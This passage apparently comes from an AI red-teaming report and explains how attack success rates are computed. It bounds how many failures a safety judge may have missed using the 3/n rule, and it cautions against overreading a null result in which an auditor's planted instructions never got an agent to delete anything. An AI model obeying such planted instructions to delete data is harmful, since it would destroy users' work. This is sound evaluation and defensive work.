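The same searches give rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, depending on how many attempts the auditor gets. Dividing the 24 failures by all 534 attempts would give 4.5%, but that figure depends heavily on the stopping rule. The record uses first attempts instead because every search made one.

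The entry for the judge shows how many failures the testers could have missed. People checked 60 of the 510 attempts that the judge had marked safe and found no mistakes. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 5% of those 510, or about 25, could still be failures, which is as many as the search found.

The record also keeps readers from overinterpreting the null results. The auditor made 120 attempts with planted instructions and never got the agent to delete anything, but those attempts came from only eight seeds. Even if the auditor could succeed on 31% of all such seeds, there would be about a 5% chance that all eight were seeds on which it fails (0.69<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.05).
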